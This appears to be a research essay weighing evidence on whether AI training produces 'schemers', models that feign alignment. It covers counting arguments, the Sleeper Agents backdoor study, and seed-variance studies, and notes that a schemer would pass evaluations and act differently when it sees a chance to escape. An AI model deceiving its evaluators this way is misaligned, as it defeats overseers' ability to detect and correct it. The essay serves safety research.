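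Even from ordinary starting weights, the bias towards large regions does not guarantee good results. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (Fan, Sandlund and Ko, 2025) confirmed that poisoned solutions occupy smaller regions on two standard image tasks. But with a small fraction of the data, ordinary training found large regions that generalised very badly and missed much better solutions in small regions. Good generalisation and large volume coincide when there is enough data. None of these experiments directly tests whether honest models occupy larger regions than schemers.

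### Turner and Habryka on deliberately trained deception

Turner used the minefield result in January 2024, in a discussion on the forum LessWrong of *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger (username "evhub"), Denison and colleagues. Hubinger also co-wrote the essay on path dependence. The researchers had deliberately trained language models to behave deceptively and found that the deception survived safety training. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, agreed that this was not strong evidence that deceptive models would arise by themselves, but he thought it was some evidence, because it suggested that such deception was not very unnatural for an AI.

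Turner replied that it was hardly evidence at all. He restated Habryka's reasoning as a general rule: if researchers train for a property and get it, that is meaningful evidence that training might produce the property even when nobody aims for it. He rejected this rule because Huang and colleagues had trained for poor generalisation and got it, yet ordinary training almost never produces it.

Habryka answered that the strength of the evidence depends on the effort involved. If somebody taught a language model to play a video game using less than 0.1% of the compute spent on pre-training, he would take that as substantial evidence that playing the game was a natural extension of what the model could already do. The language models of the time had learned this kind of deception quickly, he argued, whereas they could not learn many other objectives however they were trained. He added that he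 and Turner had learned little new from the result, but that he had met many people who considered such behaviour very unnatural for AI systems.

Turner's counterexample shows that the general rule is false. It also weakens the version that takes account of effort, since Huang and colleagues easily found bad solutions from every point they tried. Still, if Hubinger's team had tried hard to train a deceptive model and failed, people would reasonably have taken the failure as a sign that such models are unlikely to arise by accident. By the rules of probability, the team's success must then count at least slightly the other way. How much depends on how surprising the success was, and neither Habryka nor Turner seems to have been surprised.

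### Whether scheming has a record like overfitting's

Overfitting is easy to detect, and researchers routinely check for it by comparing a network's accuracy on its training data with its accuracy on held-out data. They had good reason to check, because textbooks once taught that networks with more weights than examples would overfit. Mingard and colleagues trained up to a million small networks in a single experiment. If a million independent runs of one recipe produced no case of massive overfitting, the rate of massive overfitting under that recipe would be below about three in a million. Nobody keeps such a tally for the whole field, and real runs use many different recipes, but the record is long enough that massive overfitting under standard recipes seems very unlikely.

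Scheming has no comparable record. Few runs, if any, have produced models that meet the conditions in Carlsmith's estimate, and the test that exposes overfitting doesn't expose schemers. Bayes' rule shows how much this matters. If G stands for good performance on held-back data, then

$$\frac{\Pr(\text{schemer}\mid G)}{\Pr(\text{honest}\mid G)}=\frac{\Pr(G\mid\text{schemer})}{\Pr(G\mid\text{honest})}\times\frac{\Pr(\text{schemer})}{\Pr(\text{honest})}.$$

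If "overfitted" replaces "schemer", the first ratio on the right is practically zero, so one good test score practically rules out overfitting. But a capable schemer would do well on any test it thought was part of its training or evaluation, so the ratio is close to one and a good score barely changes the odds. If the ratio is exactly one, even a million such scores leave the odds unchanged. A long record of good outcomes would help only if it came from tests on which schemers and honest models tend to behave differently.

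Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu of the company Mechanize have come closest to claiming a track record on scheming. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), a reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they point out that millions of people use AI systems every day, in many situations that never appeared in the training data and often with new tools and powers. Yet people rarely, if ever, catch the systems plotting to kill everyone. Barnett and colleagues grant that the systems could all be hiding their motives, but they consider this implausible without specific evidence, like the suspicion that a colleague who brings home-made biscuits to the office is trying to poison everyone.

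This record is good evidence that models don't tend to pursue strange goals openly whenever a situation is unfamiliar, because users would have noticed. It is much weaker evidence against schemers. The millions of conversations involve far fewer models, and all the copies of a model come from one training run. A schemer would also behave well in most of these conversations.

Barnett and colleagues see this last point as a flaw in the theory, because a theory that fits any behaviour cannot be tested. Their complaint is fair against anyone who treats friendly behaviour as a sign of scheming. But if schemers and honest models would behave alike, friendly behaviour supports neither side, and people are left with whatever they believed beforehand. The biscuits seem harmless because everyone knows that colleagues rarely poison each other. We have no such background knowledge about advanced AI systems,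 and the dispute is largely about what to assume without it.

### What a weighted count would predict

Hubinger accepted much of the criticism. He replied that counting functions is never sound, and that a count that predicts overfitting is based on the wrong measure. He would instead count the settings of the weights, or the algorithms that a network could implement, counting simpler ones more heavily. Many more settings of the weights compute a simple function than a convoluted one, as the results of Mingard and colleagues also suggest. This kind of count predicts that networks will generalise, so the fact that they do is not an objection to it.

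Hubinger also conceded that nobody understands the space of weights well enough to do such a count effectively. Turner took this as a reason to doubt that anyone had made a valid counting argument about schemers. He argued that a repaired version would have to estimate how much of weight space leads to scheming, which is much harder than counting functions. He considered the matter settled until somebody produced such an argument.

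Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, defended the weighted count in a discussion of the AI Optimists essay after August 2025. He described counting and simplicity as two ways of looking at the same thing. "Helpfulness" is one possible goal among many, such as "aardvark" and "abacus". A short specification can cover the whole list by leaving the goal blank and letting random bits fill it in. A measure that favours simplicity gives this specification a lot of weight because it is short, and most ways to fill the blank are not "helpfulness".

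Byrnes then explained why ordinary generalisation does not reassure him. If a model is capable enough, almost any goal is compatible with its training data, because the best way to serve that goal is to give the right answers until training is over. He granted that few possible networks can plan and deceive well, which is evidence against a trained model having those abilities. But he argued that anyone discussing powerful AI has already assumed that training produced them. He also granted that deception takes extra computation, since a deceiver must keep track of both the truth and its false story, though he thought this evidence against schemers might be tiny.

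Another participant in the discussion asked what counting contributes once simplicity determines the weights, and cited an experiment by Langosco and colleagues. In that experiment, an AI trained on a video game where the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to run right instead of collecting the coin. Moving the coin in about 2% of the training levels was enough to correct this, although astronomically many odd goals would still have fitted the data. Byrnes answered that scheming was far beyond the abilities of such a small system, so its good behaviour could not show that training avoids schemers.

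The argument from simplicity also depends on what "simple" means for a neural network. Belrose wrote that she would be "shocked" if networks' bias towards simple functions had anything to do with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes a function. Byrnes's short specification with a blank is simple in roughly that sense. If Belrose is right, his equivalence may hold for programs but be a poor guide to trained networks.

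Carlsmith's reply did not rely on any particular measure. He distinguished two possible lessons from the failure of the overfitting argument. One is that hazy counting has proved too unreliable to trust. To test this, he returned to Bob, the man choosing a restaurant, and imagined him choosing an afternoon activity in a city with a thousand cinemas, a hundred golf courses and one escape room. Counting the options suggests that Bob will go to the cinema, but he plays golf. Carlsmith doubted that this should make us confident that Bob will avoid the city's many Chinese restaurants that evening. Counting was a reasonable starting point for both predictions, even though the first happened to be wrong.

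The other lesson is that whatever steers training away from overfitting also steers it away from schemers. Carlsmith found this more interesting, but he wanted to know what kind of model training prefers. If it prefers models that behave alike on old and new data, a schemer might qualify, because it pursues the same goal on both. If it prefers simple models, schemers might have an advantage because their goals can be very simple, though Carlsmith doubts that this outweighs the extra reasoning that scheming requires. He agreed that direct evidence of a preference against schemers could quickly outweigh any count.

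The overfitting parallel therefore seriously weakens the strict counting argument, on which Carlsmith did not rest his case. It also weakens the hazy version, but that version keeps some force. In May 2026, one critic similarly argued that counting arguments provide some evidence, but less of it the less they reflect how developers train their systems. The critic gave the example of all possible DNA sequences that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse. Hardly any of those animals would have legs, yet evolution reliably produces legs.

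### The credence of 0.1%

Belrose and Pope conclude that they would assign very low credence, "perhaps 0.1% or less", to scheming emerging spontaneously in future AI systems. Someone who started from Carlsmith's figure of 25% would need evidence favouring "no scheming" by 333 to one to reach 0.1%. But the two figures are not strictly comparable, because Carlsmith assumes a goal-directed model that understands its situation, while Belrose and Pope refer to future AI systems in general, many of which might never become capable of scheming.

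Refuting the arguments for scheming only removes reasons to believe in it, so it could not justify such a low figure by itself. The AI Optimists essay briefly gives positive reasons to doubt scheming and promises a fuller treatment later. It argues that deep networks work like collections of shallower ones, which would struggle with the long chains of reasoning that scheming seems to need. It also argues that networks favour functions whose output changes little when the input changes a little, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour drastically when it notices a subtle sign that it can escape. Belrose and Pope add that networks are better compared to parts of the brain than to abstract theories of ideal reasoners, and that the brain's language areas do not secretly pursue goals of their own.

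They also doubt that an AI has a "true" goal behind its behaviour. They see talk of goals as a way of classifying patterns of behaviour, so they think people can predict an AI's goals from the behaviour in its training data. Carlsmith objected that explicit goals seem to explain some human actions. For example, he buys a plane ticket to New York because he wants to go there. He agreed that scheming would be a much stranger hypothesis if AI systems had goals only in a loose sense.

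All these reasons concern how networks work rather than how many runs turned out well. Researchers could test some of them directly, for instance by measuring how abruptly large models can learn to change their behaviour without special training. One commenter agreed with Belrose and Pope that counting arguments are weak, but thought it too early to be so confident about the inner workings of future systems. Belrose replied that she expected AIs to be much more aligned than humans, because people will have far more control over AIs than over each other.

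A seed study could do little to settle whether the 0.1% figure is right. Even if it were a per-run probability, it would be far too low for tens of clean runs to confirm or rule out. A confirmed schemer among thirty runs would count against the figure, since at that rate only about 3% of such studies would find one. Belrose and Pope could still ask whether the schemer had emerged spontaneously or whether something in the training recipe had rewarded it for scheming.

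## The case that differences between runs support counting arguments

People who take schemers seriously can point to training runs that end differently. If two runs of the same recipe produce models that fit the data equally well but behave differently elsewhere, the data does not determine which solution training reaches. A schemer may also be among the solutions that fit the data.

The first half of this argument, that the data leaves several solutions open, is sound, and by 2020 there was good evidence for it. The problem is in inferring from this that the number of possible schemers is informative.

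### A hundred fine-tunings of one language model

The best-known evidence comes from McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. They took BERT, a language model that Google had pre-trained on a large body of text, and fine-tuned it (trained it further on one specific task) 100 times. All 100 runs began with the same BERT weights and differed only in the starting weights of a small classifier on top of BERT and the order of the training examples.

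The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "She turned to him" follows from "Finally she turned back to him." The 100 models answered similarly on 9,815 new pairs from the same source as the training data. Any two agreed on 93.1% of the pairs on average, and all 100 got the same 526 wrong.

McCoy and colleagues then used a test called HANS, whose sentence pairs expose models that rely on shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made up only of its words. This fails on "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", which contain the same words although neither implies the other.

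| Test | Lowest score | Highest score | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test | 83.6% | 84.8% | 84% |
| All pairs where shared words mislead | 5% | 55% | 28% |
| Only pairs that swap subject and object | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| Only pairs with a passive sentence | 0% | 4% | 1% |

Guessing would give 50% on the three diagnostic rows. Some models had apparently learned a good deal about who did what to whom, while others ignored word order almost completely, and this difference did not show up in their ordinary scores. But how much the models agreed depended on the test. All 100 failed in the same way on the last row, and their scores were fairly consistent on five of the six main categories in HANS.

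McCoy and colleagues suggested that training can end in many low points of the loss, all "equally attractive", so which one a run reaches is essentially arbitrary. This comes close to the uniform draw that the strict counting argument assumes. They considered their explanation likely but did not test it.

### Fifty image classifiers

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training pipeline underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training domain.

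In one experiment, researchers trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, 50 times on a large collection of labelled photographs, changing only the seed. On ordinary test photographs, the models averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On pixelated photographs, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, about 24 times as large.

These models disagree less than the BERT models do. If their scores follow a bell curve, about 95% lie between 15% and 24.5%. In that case, every model was bad at pixelated photographs and some were worse than others, which looks more like variation within one solution than like several distinct solutions.

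D'Amour and colleagues also warn that training from different seeds produces only some of the models that would do nearly as well. So a pipeline may be underspecified even if the models from different seeds agree, although disagreement between them can show that it is underspecified.

### What later studies changed

Later work on the BERT models found less variety than "many local minima" suggests. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja and colleagues (2022) asked which fine-tuned models lie in the same basin, roughly meaning that the loss stays low along a straight line between their weights. The models fell into two main groups. Those in the larger group took some account of sentence structure, while those in the smaller group relied on which words appeared, regardless of order. A model's group predicted its score on the misleading pairs, though Juneja and colleagues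 describe the link as continuous, so the boundary is not sharp. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), the two groups' internal features differ mainly in the later layers.

All these models started from the same pre-trained BERT, and McCoy and colleagues guessed that repeating the pre-training as well would produce even more variety. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) supports this guess. The study compared models from 266 pre-training seeds, all with nearly the same loss, and still found large differences in how they generalised after fine-tuning. In a smaller experiment, seven pre-trained models were each fine-tuned with 14 seeds. Whichever fine-tuning seed was used, the good models never scored below 0.31 on the study's measure of generalisation and the bad ones never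 scored above 0.10. Only borderline models did well with some fine-tuning seeds and badly with others. With 43 pre-training seeds and ten fine-tunings of each, the pre-training seed accounted for 73.6% of the variation.

To find the cause of these differences, the same study recombined the starting weights and data orders of ten seeds, which gave 100 models. Scores depended on the particular combination of the two. A seed's original score did not predict how well its starting weights did with other data orders (a correlation of −0.12) or how well its data order did with other starting weights (0.02).

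How much runs differ also depends on model size. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured how much next-word probabilities differ between models trained from different seeds. The models first became more alike, then diverged, and late in training the larger ones converged again while the smaller ones never did. This is a reason not to assume that large models disagree as much as BERT did. But Fehlauer and colleagues also found that models converged faster and more reliably on common words than on rare ones, and an average over ordinary text is weak evidence about unusual situations, where a schemer would act differently.

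Some apparent disagreement between runs is only noise from a limited test set. After 1,000 fine-tunings of the smaller BERT on a paraphrase task, test scores had a standard deviation of 0.80 points, but *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets and Distributions* (2023) estimates that only 0.21 points would remain on unlimited test data. For the larger BERT, it estimates that nearly all of the spread would remain, 2.08 of 2.24 points. Test-set noise is far too small to explain a range from 0% to 66%, as in McCoy's experiment.

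### Hubinger's two worlds

Evan Hubinger used the BERT result in a 2022 talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, which argues that training will by default produce schemers (he calls them "deceptively aligned" models). He points out that a schemer and an honest model behave alike in training, so the outcome depends on training's inductive biases, its tendency to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. He gives the example of a network that learns to separate blue shapes of one form from red shapes of another. Sorting by colour and sorting by form both fit the data, but training always produces a network that sorts by colour. Runs can therefore all agree even when more than one solution fits the data.

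Hubinger thinks these biases are poorly understood, so he works through two simplified worlds. In one, with high path dependence, different runs can end in very different models depending on the route training takes. He cites McCoy and colleagues, and also reinforcement learning, where the same setup sometimes learns a task and sometimes learns almost nothing. He also cites a paper arguing that researchers can manufacture a significant result by running the same training several times and reporting the best run.

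In a world of low path dependence, similar training processes all converge on essentially the same simple solution. As evidence, he cites grokking, in which a small network trained on arithmetic makes no visible progress towards the general rule for a long time and then settles on exactly the right algorithm. He accepts in a footnote that this depended on a penalty for large weights, which is part of the training setup. He also cites Mingard and colleagues, who found that training resembles drawing weights at random. He thinks low path dependence is slightly more likely than high, but he considers both possible and grants that the truth may lie between them.

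Hubinger's argument for high path dependence compares the routes by which training could produce an honest model or a schemer. Early in training, a model picks up rough proxies for what its developers want, such as heading for the side of the screen where the coin always appears. To become honest, it must either perfect these proxies before it understands its own training, or acquire an accurate pointer to what the developers want. He expects both routes to be long, because each further correction improves performance less. Turning a proxy into a long-term goal is a much simpler change. The model then has a reason to do whatever training rewards, so it performs as well as its understanding allows.

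Hubinger counts solutions only for the world of low path dependence, not in that argument, and he uses the count as a first approximation to simplicity. In his count, there is essentially one way to have exactly the goals the developers intend, several ways to point to those goals, and a huge number of long-term goals that a schemer could have. A kind with more members takes less information to specify, so he thinks schemers are simpler. He concedes that they need extra steps of reasoning, which would count against them if training favoured fast computation. But he doubts that it favours speed enough, partly because the smallest networks that can fit their data tend to generalise badly.

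Hubinger's best guess is that scheming is the default both in the world where training runs agree and in the world where they differ, so neither result decides the question for him. Citing disagreement in support of counting also reverses his argument, because he uses the counting argument for the world where runs agree, and disagreement is evidence for the other one. If a schemer really is the simplest solution in the world where runs agree, a hundred nearly identical models could all be schemers.

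Runs could disagree even if the path of training made no difference. Suppose training worked exactly like a random draw of weights, and that among the settings that fit the data, 60% belonged to one solution and 40% to another. Runs would then split 60 to 40. The results of Mingard and colleagues are therefore compatible with runs that disagree, even though Hubinger cites them as evidence for the world where runs converge.

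### From two solutions to a third

A split between runs gives precise information about the solutions that appeared. Suppose 100 runs of one recipe end in two harmless solutions, 60 in A and 40 in B, and the laboratory would have recognised any other solution. The 95% interval for A's share is then about 50% to 70%, and for B's about 30% to 50%.

To see what the split reveals about a third solution, let q be the chance that a run ends in neither A nor B, and let r be A's share of the remaining runs. The probability of this record is

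$$\Pr(60\text{ A},\,40\text{ B})=\binom{100}{60}\,r^{60}(1-r)^{40}\times(1-q)^{100}.$$

Only the last factor contains q, and it is the formula for 100 clean runs. So the 95% upper bound on q is 3.0%, the same as if all 100 runs had ended in A. The Good–Turing estimate of unseen solutions is also zero in both cases. A laboratory that saw two harmless solutions in 100 runs has therefore learned as much about a rare schemer as one that saw a single harmless solution 100 times.

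Disagreement between runs therefore proves that training can reach at least two solutions with sizeable probability, but not that it can reach a schemer at all. The BERT models differed in how much they relied on sentence structure, and none of them had plans. It seems plausible that the training data of a much more capable model might not determine its goals, just as BERT's training data did not determine its grammar. But this is an analogy between goals and grammar, and more BERT runs would not test it.

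A split between runs also doesn't show that training could reach many other solutions. The 100 BERT models fell into two main groups. A recipe whose runs split 60 to 40 might have two reachable solutions or two thousand, as long as the others are rare even when combined.

Differences between runs also don't show that more numerous solutions are more likely, and a 2018 experiment suggests otherwise. McCoy and colleagues recount that McCoy, Linzen and Robert Frank trained six types of network, 100 times each, on artificial data that fitted two different rules equally well. Some types followed the same rule in every run, while in others some runs strongly favoured one rule and some the other. Both rules fitted the data for every type, so a plain count of rules would predict the same split for all of them. A count weighted by simplicity could explain the difference, because a rule may be simple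 for one type of network and complicated for another. But the explanation would then depend on the weights, and somebody would have to work them out for schemers.

A defender of counting could reply, with some justification, that disagreement between runs should at least make us expect more surprises. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that a recipe is tight, so that every run ends in the same solution, or loose, so that runs split between two common solutions and have a 1% chance of ending in a third. Before any runs, this person gives the third solution a 0.5% chance per run. A 60 to 40 split rules out the tight recipe and raises the figure to 1%, whereas 100 identical runs would have lowered it to practically zero. So disagreement can be evidence for unseen solutions, and it refutes the claim that the recipe allows only one outcome. But this person assumed the 1% for loose recipes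 before seeing any runs, and any claim that the third solution is a schemer would also be an assumption.

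## What larger seed studies found at the extremes

More training runs nearly always widen the gap between the best and worst results, because a larger sample is likely to include more extreme results at both ends. For the dispute over schemers, it matters more whether large studies also find models of a different kind, which a hundred runs could easily miss.

### Ten thousand runs of one image classifier

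Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, searched for "black swans", seeds that produce radically different results. He trained a small image classifier for 30 seconds with each of the first 10,000 seeds on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of photographs in ten classes. He also trained 500 networks for twice as long, and fine-tuned three larger pre-trained networks 50 times each on ImageNet, a much bigger collection.

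| Recipe | Runs | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, short training | 10,000 | 90.02% | 0.23 | 89.01% | 90.83% |
| CIFAR-10, longer training | 500 | 90.70% | 0.20 | 90.14% | 91.41% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 pre-trained with labels | 50 | 75.48% | 0.10 | 75.25% | 75.69% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 pre-trained without labels | 50 | 75.15% | 0.08 | 74.98% | 75.35% |
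| ImageNet, vision transformer | 50 | 76.83% | 0.11 | 76.63% | 77.09% |

Picard concluded that black swans exist because the best and worst of the 10,000 runs differed by 1.82 percentage points, a gap large enough in his field to help get a paper published. The gap matters for ranking methods by accuracy, but it isn't evidence of a different kind of network. The 10,000 scores form a single peak, and 10,000 draws from a bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation would typically range from about 89.1% to 90.9%, close to what Picard found.

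Picard was more cautious about ImageNet. The scores there formed a less regular shape, which he attributed to having only 50 runs. He was not confident that the gap of about half a point would stay below one point with more seeds. A bell curve would give a gap of about 0.8 points after 10,000 runs, so he probably doubted that the scores followed a bell curve, which 50 runs are too few to settle. He also thought the runs probably understated the variation, because all 50 runs of each network started from the same pre-trained weights.

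### Whether lucky seeds stay lucky

In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Keller Jordan trained 60,000 CIFAR-10 networks at each of three training lengths and tested another 60,000 untrained networks. After the longest training, the standard deviation of accuracy was 0.15 percentage points, and the best and worst networks differed by 1.4 points.

To find out whether the best networks were really better, Jordan split the test photographs in half. The networks that scored in the top quarter on the first half beat the average on the second half by only 0.02 points. The network that scored highest on the first half did no better than average on the second.

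The explanation is that a network's mistakes on different photographs are almost independent. For example, 36.2% of the networks labelled one difficult photograph correctly and 60.7% labelled another correctly. If these successes were independent, 21.97% of networks would get both right, and the actual figure was 21.83%. A network's score therefore behaves like the total of many separate coin flips, each with its own bias. Jordan estimates the real variation in quality by subtracting the variance that the coin flips would produce:

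$$\hat\sigma^2=\frac{m}{m-1}\left(\operatorname{Var}[\text{err}_S]-\frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\operatorname{Var}[\text{err}_i]\right).$$

Here m is the number of test photographs, err_S is a network's error rate on all of them, err_i is 1 if it gets photograph i wrong and 0 otherwise, and the variances are taken over runs. If errors on different photographs varied independently between runs, the error rate would have a standard deviation of 0.145 points. The measured value is 0.149, which leaves a real standard deviation of only 0.033 points.

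Jordan found only five pairs of photographs whose errors departed from independence by more than two percentage points. This is better evidence against hidden kinds of network than a single peak in the distribution of accuracy would be, because two kinds could have equal accuracy but make different mistakes. If both kinds were common, the mistakes typical of each would tend to occur together. A rare kind could still go undetected. If 1% of runs got two particular photographs wrong and all the others got both right, the departure would be 0.01 − 0.01², or just under one percentage point.

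Networks trained from different seeds differ more on unfamiliar input. Jordan trained 1,000 networks on ImageNet and estimated that the standard deviation of their true accuracy was 0.034 percentage points on ordinary test photographs but 0.257 points on sketches. Some seeds produced networks that were really better at classifying sketches, and Jordan did not know why.

Other measures can vary far more. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) measured how often one can prove that small changes to an input leave a network's answer unchanged. Across ten seeds, the standard deviation was 28.8 points, and the best and worst seeds differed by 83 points. The paper contrasts these figures with the 0.1 and 0.5 points that Picard found on ImageNet.

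### Fifty language models and two outliers

Pre-training a language model takes much more compute than training a small image classifier, so studies of language models use fewer seeds. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added 45 runs to five existing ones from the Pythia family of open language models, giving ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Training was broadly consistent across seeds, except for two outliers at the largest size.

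Van der Wal and colleagues noticed the outliers in three ways. They flagged any model whose accuracy on four tests was more than two standard deviations from the mean for its size. The same two runs had sudden spikes in their training loss. The third method used "training maps", which sort training into five states based on statistics of the weights. Ordinary runs passed through the states in order, while the outliers fell back into earlier ones. The maps diverged long before the accuracy scores did, but reliably predicting final accuracy still required at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps.

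Two outliers in ten runs are compatible with a rate from about 3% to 56%. At each smaller size, ten runs without an outlier are compatible with a rate of up to 26%, so the study can't show whether larger models are more prone to failure.

A rule based on standard deviations can also miss a group of failures because the failures themselves increase the standard deviation. Suppose a share q of the runs fail equally badly and all the others score alike. The failed runs then lie

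$$\sqrt{\frac{1-q}{q}}$$

standard deviations from the mean. That is 3 if one run in ten fails, 2 if two fail and about 1.5 if three fail. With three equal failures in ten runs, the two-standard-deviation rule would flag none of them.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, tested for particular abilities in Pythia models of the same five sizes, with ten seeds per size. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. Some of the smaller models never learned this, but all ten models did at both 160 million and 410 million weights, apparently including the two outliers. The ability appeared abruptly and at different times in different runs, though earlier on average in larger models. A seed study may therefore count a model as lacking an ability that slightly longer training would have produced.

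### Two clusters behind one average

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) give the clearest evidence that runs can fall into separate groups. They trained small language models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 seeds at each model size. At many sizes, the runs formed one cluster that did well and another that did badly. As the models grew, the share of successful runs and the average score rose gradually, but the most common score jumped when the successful cluster became the larger one. Someone who trained one model at each size could easily have concluded that the ability only becomes possible at a certain size.

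In a second experiment, Zhao and colleagues took a language model with half a billion weights, reset its final layers in 80 different ways and continued training each copy. The training data was mostly news text, with some questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. When exam questions made up 10% of the data, some runs scored near zero because they didn't produce valid answers, while others scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. But the distribution of training loss across the runs had a single smooth peak. The exam results still formed clusters when the researchers replaced right-or-wrong scoring with a continuous measure, so the scoring method had not created them.

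Increasing model size can make runs more alike or less alike. With the same 10% mix, a model three times as large scored around or above the guessing level in all 80 runs. But in an experiment on English grammar, where the training examples for the task fitted two different rules, runs of the larger model differed more. Models with three layers mostly scored around 70% on sentences where the two rules give different answers. With six layers, most runs scored 100% because they had learned the correct rule, and some scored 0% because they had learned the other one.

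In *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026) ran 36 fine-tuning recipes 59 times each and found similar splits. One recipe trained RoBERTa-large, a language model, to recognise made-up answers. Most runs scored about 0.97 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5, but 12 of the 59 fell below 0.70, and several of those were close to guessing. Almost no run scored near the mean of 0.884.

Small samples often missed the failed runs. Choi and colleagues tested a rule that approves a recipe if its mean minus two standard deviations is at least 0.70. The rule approved 16 recipes based on their first five runs but only 11 based on all 59. When the first few runs include no failures, the standard deviation looks small and the recipe looks safe. At a failure rate of 12 in 59, five runs would include no failures about a third of the time.

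The measure that researchers usually watch can also fail to show a split between runs. *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection* (2026) studied world models, which learn to predict how an environment will respond to actions. In one set of eight runs with identical code, five collapsed even though the usual measure of prediction error kept improving. In one group of runs, the one with the worst prediction error late in training earned by far the most reward.

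The image generators in *The FID Lottery* show a milder version of the pattern. When only the data order varied, most runs had almost the same score, but a few were noticeably worse, and the paper likens these to training failures. Varying only the starting weights produced a roughly symmetric spread of scores.

### Smooth tails and separate clusters

Ordinary runs can help estimate how often extreme ones occur if both belong to a single smooth distribution. With a bell curve, fifty runs are enough to estimate the standard deviation to within about 10%. That puts the frequency of a score four standard deviations below the mean somewhere between once in 7,000 runs and once in 230,000. The estimate is rough, but it covers an event that fifty runs would almost never include. Jordan's results suggest that such extrapolation can work for accuracy. A bell curve predicts a gap of about 1.3 points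 between the best and worst of 60,000 networks, and the actual gap was 1.4.

Measuring the main group's scores more precisely does not help estimate how often runs land in a separate cluster, because the spread of those scores does not depend on that rate. As in the earlier example of a rare third solution, a run that ends elsewhere shows only that it missed the cluster. After fifty runs that all end in the main group, the upper bound on the cluster's rate is still 5.8%.

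Extrapolating from the wrong distribution can give absurd estimates of how likely rare results are. If Picard's 10,000 scores followed a bell curve exactly, a network's chance of scoring below 85% would be about one in 10^105. But if training failed completely once in every 20,000 runs on average, there would still be a 61% chance of seeing no failure in 10,000 runs. The scores near 90% can't show which of these is right.

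### Where a schemer would fall

Schemers would most plausibly form a separate cluster. A model that meets only some of the conditions for scheming has no reason to scheme, so there may be few intermediate cases between honest models and schemers. This is a guess about systems that nobody has studied in large numbers, and the boundary could be less sharp. Carlsmith's definition allows for mixed motives, and training runs might differ gradually in how much the model's good behaviour depends on a plan to gain power. Mild cases would then be more common than severe ones, and a laboratory that could measure this dependence might extrapolate from the mild cases to the severe ones.

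Accuracy would not reveal a schemer in either case, because a schemer scores well. Its score would fall in the main peak with those of the other runs, even though its aims would put it in a separate cluster. Unlike a schemer, the collapsed runs and the two Pythia outliers performed poorly enough for researchers to recognise them.

The number of seeds in a study therefore limits how common an unseen outcome could be only if the study's measurements would have detected that outcome. The last column below gives the 95% upper bound on the rate of any such outcome.

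| Study | Runs of one recipe | What it measured | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan, CIFAR-10 | 60,000 | Accuracy and individual errors on ordinary photographs | 0.005% |
| Picard, CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | Accuracy on ordinary photographs | 0.03% |
| Jordan, ImageNet | 1,000 | Accuracy on ordinary and altered images | 0.3% |
| Zhao and colleagues, addition | 200 | Sums longer than those in training | 1.5% |
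| Choi and colleagues | 59 | Recognition of made-up answers | 5.0% |
| van der Wal and colleagues | 10 | Language tests, training loss and weight statistics | 26% |

The largest samples, like those of Mingard and colleagues, come from small classifiers, where the measurements reveal least about behaviour in unfamiliar situations. The studies that found clear clusters used far fewer runs, and the clusters were common enough to appear in a sample of tens of runs. None of these studies tested for scheming, and they leave open whether training a language model occasionally, perhaps once in a thousand runs, produces a model that scores like the others but behaves differently when circumstances change.

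## Whether the chance lies in the run or in the training recipe

A 25% chance of a schemer can mean two things. It can mean that one in four runs of a known training recipe produces a schemer, so each new seed has an independent 25% chance of producing one. Or it can mean that we are unsure what the recipe does, and think there is a 25% chance that it produces a schemer whatever the seed. The odds for the first run are the same either way, but the same seed study should change our estimate by very different amounts depending on which we meant.

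### What ten clean runs teach

If the training recipe fully determines whether a run produces a schemer, then p, the chance of a schemer per run, is either 0 or 1, and a single run shows which, provided the laboratory would recognise a schemer. One run without a schemer lowers the probability of a schemer from 25% to zero, and further seeds add no information.

Suppose instead that each run is known to have an independent 25% chance of producing a schemer. Ten runs would then all be clean by luck 5.6% of the time (0.75^10), and the eleventh would still have a 25% chance of producing one.

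Ten clean runs are also evidence about whether the chance lies in the run or in the recipe. They are 75% likely if the recipe determines the outcome and 5.6% likely if the runs are independent, a ratio of about 13 to one. Someone who initially thought the two possibilities equally likely would now put the chance of a schemer in the eleventh run at 1.7%.

Most opinions fall somewhere in between, and a Beta prior is a simple way to write one down. It treats the opinion as if it came from a record of earlier runs, of which *a* ended in schemers and *b* were clean. The record is imaginary, and its numbers need not be whole. The share of schemers in it is the person's best guess for the next run, and its length shows how firmly they hold that guess. To learn from real runs, the person adds them to the record. After n clean runs, the estimate is therefore

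$$\frac{a}{a+b+n}.$$

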